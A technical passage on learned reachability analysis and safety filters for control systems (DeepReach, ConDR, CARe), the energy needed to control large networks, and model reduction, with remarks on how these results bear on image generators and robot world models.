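Contract2Reach trains a separate network for each moment, working backward from the end. Each network fits a weighted average of V at the next moment and the best V within a short move, capped at the current safety margin. The resulting equation has only one solution and, unlike the discounted equation in latent safety filters, doesn't give distant failures less weight. Lee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the true V as both step sizes shrink if every step is solved exactly, which training a network doesn't guarantee. On the 40-dimensional system, their boundaries were never missing but had the wrong number of curves in 27 slices. But 3 per cent of the states classified as safe were unsafe, compared with 0.25 per cent for the older method.

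If errors are unavoidable, they should make the filter too cautious rather than too permissive. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so its V is about as likely to be too high as too low. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) aims for a V slightly below the true one by requiring the network to satisfy the equation with a margin ε. The exact solution of this modified problem is never above the true V, and is below it by at most ε times the remaining time. An additional penalty prevents the network from meeting the requirement by classifying every state as unsafe, which happened when the extra penalties were left out.

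A trained network meets the requirement only approximately. Sampling again gives a bound on its errors, which holds for 99 per cent of randomly drawn states and times with 99.9 per cent confidence. In a six-dimensional pursuit between two aircraft, ConDR classified 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2 per cent for DeepReach. For the quadrotor, the collision rate from starting states not verified as safe fell from 8.1 to 5.2 per cent.

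Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, give a bound that holds everywhere. They prove that if the network violates the equation by at most ε₂ at every state and time, and is off by at most ε₁ at the end time T, then its V at time t is wrong by at most

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

A logic solver then searches the whole region for a point that exceeds these limits. If it finds one, the training program adds examples nearby and tries again. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the bound holds for the trained network throughout the region.

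The example has a state of two numbers, position and speed, and a network with 16 neurons. Solanki and colleagues certified an error of at most 0.243, and the final check took 5,537 seconds. An attempt to lower the bound by another tenth failed. The solver's running time limits the size of the network, so this kind of proof is currently available for systems that a grid could also handle.

The number of dimensions can mislead, because a state made of independent parts is much easier to handle than one of the same size whose numbers all affect one another. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests systems with states of up to 50 numbers. Its method is meant for problems where no formula gives the best input, so a program has to search for it at every training point. The paper proves that backpropagation can treat the input found by the search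 as a constant, which saves a great deal of computation. But the larger tests consist of independent pairs of a pursuer and an evader, with two numbers per pair. The true V is then the smallest of the pairs' separate values, so 25 grids of 100 by 100 points, or 250,000 values in total, would be enough for 25 pairs.

### The energy needed to reach a state

In a large system, the right inputs can be enormous as well as hard to compute. Engineers measure their size by the *control energy*, the sum of the squared inputs. In the example of the two rooms with one heating unit, reaching (1, 1) took an energy of 1, while reaching (1, −1) in two steps took 521.

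In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) study how this energy grows with the number of nodes in a network, where each node holds one number of the state. One of their examples is a chain in which every node passes half its value to the next and the controller acts only on the first. To put a 1 in the second node, the controller has to put a 2 in the first. For the tenth node it needs an input of 512, and for the twentieth 524,288. Putting a 1 in the last node of a chain of n nodes takes energy 4^(n−1), even though the chain passes Kalman's rank test at any length.

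For stable networks with symmetric connections, in which any two nodes affect each other equally, they prove that the hardest target at distance 1 from zero requires an energy of at least

(1 − λ²) / λ^(2(n/k − 1)).

Here n is the number of nodes, k is the number the controller acts on, n/k is rounded up, and λ is the factor by which the slowest-decaying pattern in the network shrinks at each step. With λ = 0.9 and 100 nodes, the bound is about 220 million for one controlled node and 1.3 for ten. The bound grows exponentially with n if k stays fixed, but stays at 1.3 for a network of any size if the controller acts on one node in ten.

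The formula is only a lower bound, so a low value doesn't guarantee that control takes little energy. For some networks, however, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that controlling a fixed fraction of the nodes keeps the energy constant as the network grows. They divide the network into clusters and control every node that links one cluster to another. Each cluster's controller cancels the influence of neighbouring clusters and steers its own cluster as if it were isolated.

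The same mathematics applies to sensors. If the number of sensors stays fixed as a network grows, some of the network's states become exponentially harder to detect in the measurements.

*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) shows that the problem also affects computation. In a one-way chain of more than seven nodes, moving the state in the hardest direction takes over 10^12 times as much energy as moving it in the easiest. Rounding errors then make the calculated inputs too inaccurate to bring the system to its target. Earlier work had looked for the smallest set of nodes from which a controller could steer a whole network. Chen and colleagues found that random networks needing few such nodes in theory often could not be controlled in practice, because each input had to act through a long chain. Adding a few inputs at well-chosen points shortens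 the chains and greatly reduces the energy needed.

Control can take less energy if only part of the state has to reach a target. If only the first room's temperature matters, the heating unit needs a single input of 1, whatever happens in the second room. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, found that the worst-case energy falls exponentially as the number of targeted nodes decreases. Suppose that setting every node takes a million times as much energy as setting a tenth of them. Setting 55 per cent then takes about a thousand times as much as setting a tenth. In the paper's three-node example, targeting one node instead of all three cut the energy from 382 to 66.3.

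### Whether the energy results apply to learned models

These studies concern linear networks, such as simplified models of power grids and social groups. Applied loosely to an image generator, they suggest that steering should be easy. The controller can correct every number in the unfinished image, so the fraction of controlled nodes is one. In a linear network with that much access, the controller can do nothing until the last step and then set the state to the target, using energy equal to the squared distance between the target and the state the network would have reached without control. Steering toward a reward also involves controlling only one number, the score, rather than setting each pixel to a particular value.

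A robot with a world model, by contrast, has a motor command of only a handful of numbers, while its latent state may have 98,304. If the linear results carried over, almost every direction in the latent space would be unreachable in practice. This may do little harm, since most latent states correspond to nothing real, and a sensible goal picture shows something the arm can bring about. But it suggests that a planner should score only the features that matter for the task, because a distance over the whole latent state also penalises differences that the arm can hardly influence.

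The formulas do not carry over to a generator, because its network is nonlinear, its behaviour changes from one denoising step to the next, and its connections need not be symmetric. Pasqualetti and colleagues have a version for asymmetric networks, but it can be so weak that it gives almost no information. An engineer could make a linear approximation around one run of the generator and calculate the energy for small changes to that run, but the approximation would not hold for a large edit. Chen and colleagues note that there is no general framework for controlling complex nonlinear networks.

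Stability is also a questionable assumption. A stable linear network shrinks every push over time, which is why moving distant nodes takes so much energy. A generator can instead amplify a push. Early in a run, a slight push may determine which digit it draws. Because such a large change in the result can take very little energy, low energy doesn't mean the steering is harmless.

### Smaller models and what they leave out

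If a state is too large, the obvious remedy is to describe the system with fewer numbers, which engineers call *model reduction*. Occasionally this loses no relevant information. For example, the state of two aircraft flying at the same altitude consists of six numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each. Whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, so three numbers are enough, and the grid shrinks from 10^12 points to 10^6.

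Givens and colleagues tested their filters on this problem using both the three-number and six-number descriptions. They started from states that were safe according to the exact solution and had the other aircraft use a learned pursuit strategy. ConDR's filter allowed collisions in 0.4 per cent of runs with three numbers and 7.8 per cent with six. The physics was the same, so choosing good coordinates improved safety more than changing the training method, which had lowered the rate from 9.8 to 7.8 per cent with six numbers. However, the three-number description depends on symmetry, and the aircraft's absolute positions would matter again if there were a mountain nearby.

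Another exact method splits the system into parts that do not affect each other. Thorup and colleagues could check their controller for docking in a plane against a grid solution because translation, described by four numbers, was independent of rotation, described by two. At 100 points per number, the two separate grids together have about 10^8 points, while a single grid would have 10^12. In the full problem, the split no longer works because the thrusters turn with the spacecraft, so the direction of each thrust depends on the spacecraft's orientation.

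Most reductions are approximate. For linear systems, a standard method called *balanced truncation* discards directions that the inputs can hardly affect and that hardly affect the outputs. In the two rooms with decay rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and a sensor for the sum, the discarded direction is the difference between the temperatures. Keeping only the average m gives the model m(t+1) = 0.55m(t) + u(t). Under a constant input of 1, this model settles at 2.22, while the true average settles at 2.25. For stable linear systems, a formula bounds the output error in advance.

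But the rooms settle at 2 and 2.5. If neither may exceed 2.4, the small model predicts no violation even though the second room breaks the limit. The model's output is accurate, but it leaves out the individual room values that the safety rule depends on. In this case, a filter built on the average would have to keep the average at least 0.28 below the limit, which needlessly restricts the first room.

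A learned latent state carries the same risk without the formula. Its encoder keeps whatever helped during training, and in the maze experiments of Mootz and colleagues it left out the block that the ball had to avoid. A latent state can also be large. DINO-WM's has twice as many numbers as the 128 by 128 image. It can make prediction and planning easier, but it still rules out a grid and a proof that covers every state. Compressing it to the six numbers that a grid could handle would make exact computation of V possible again, but only for a model that has discarded nearly everything the camera recorded.
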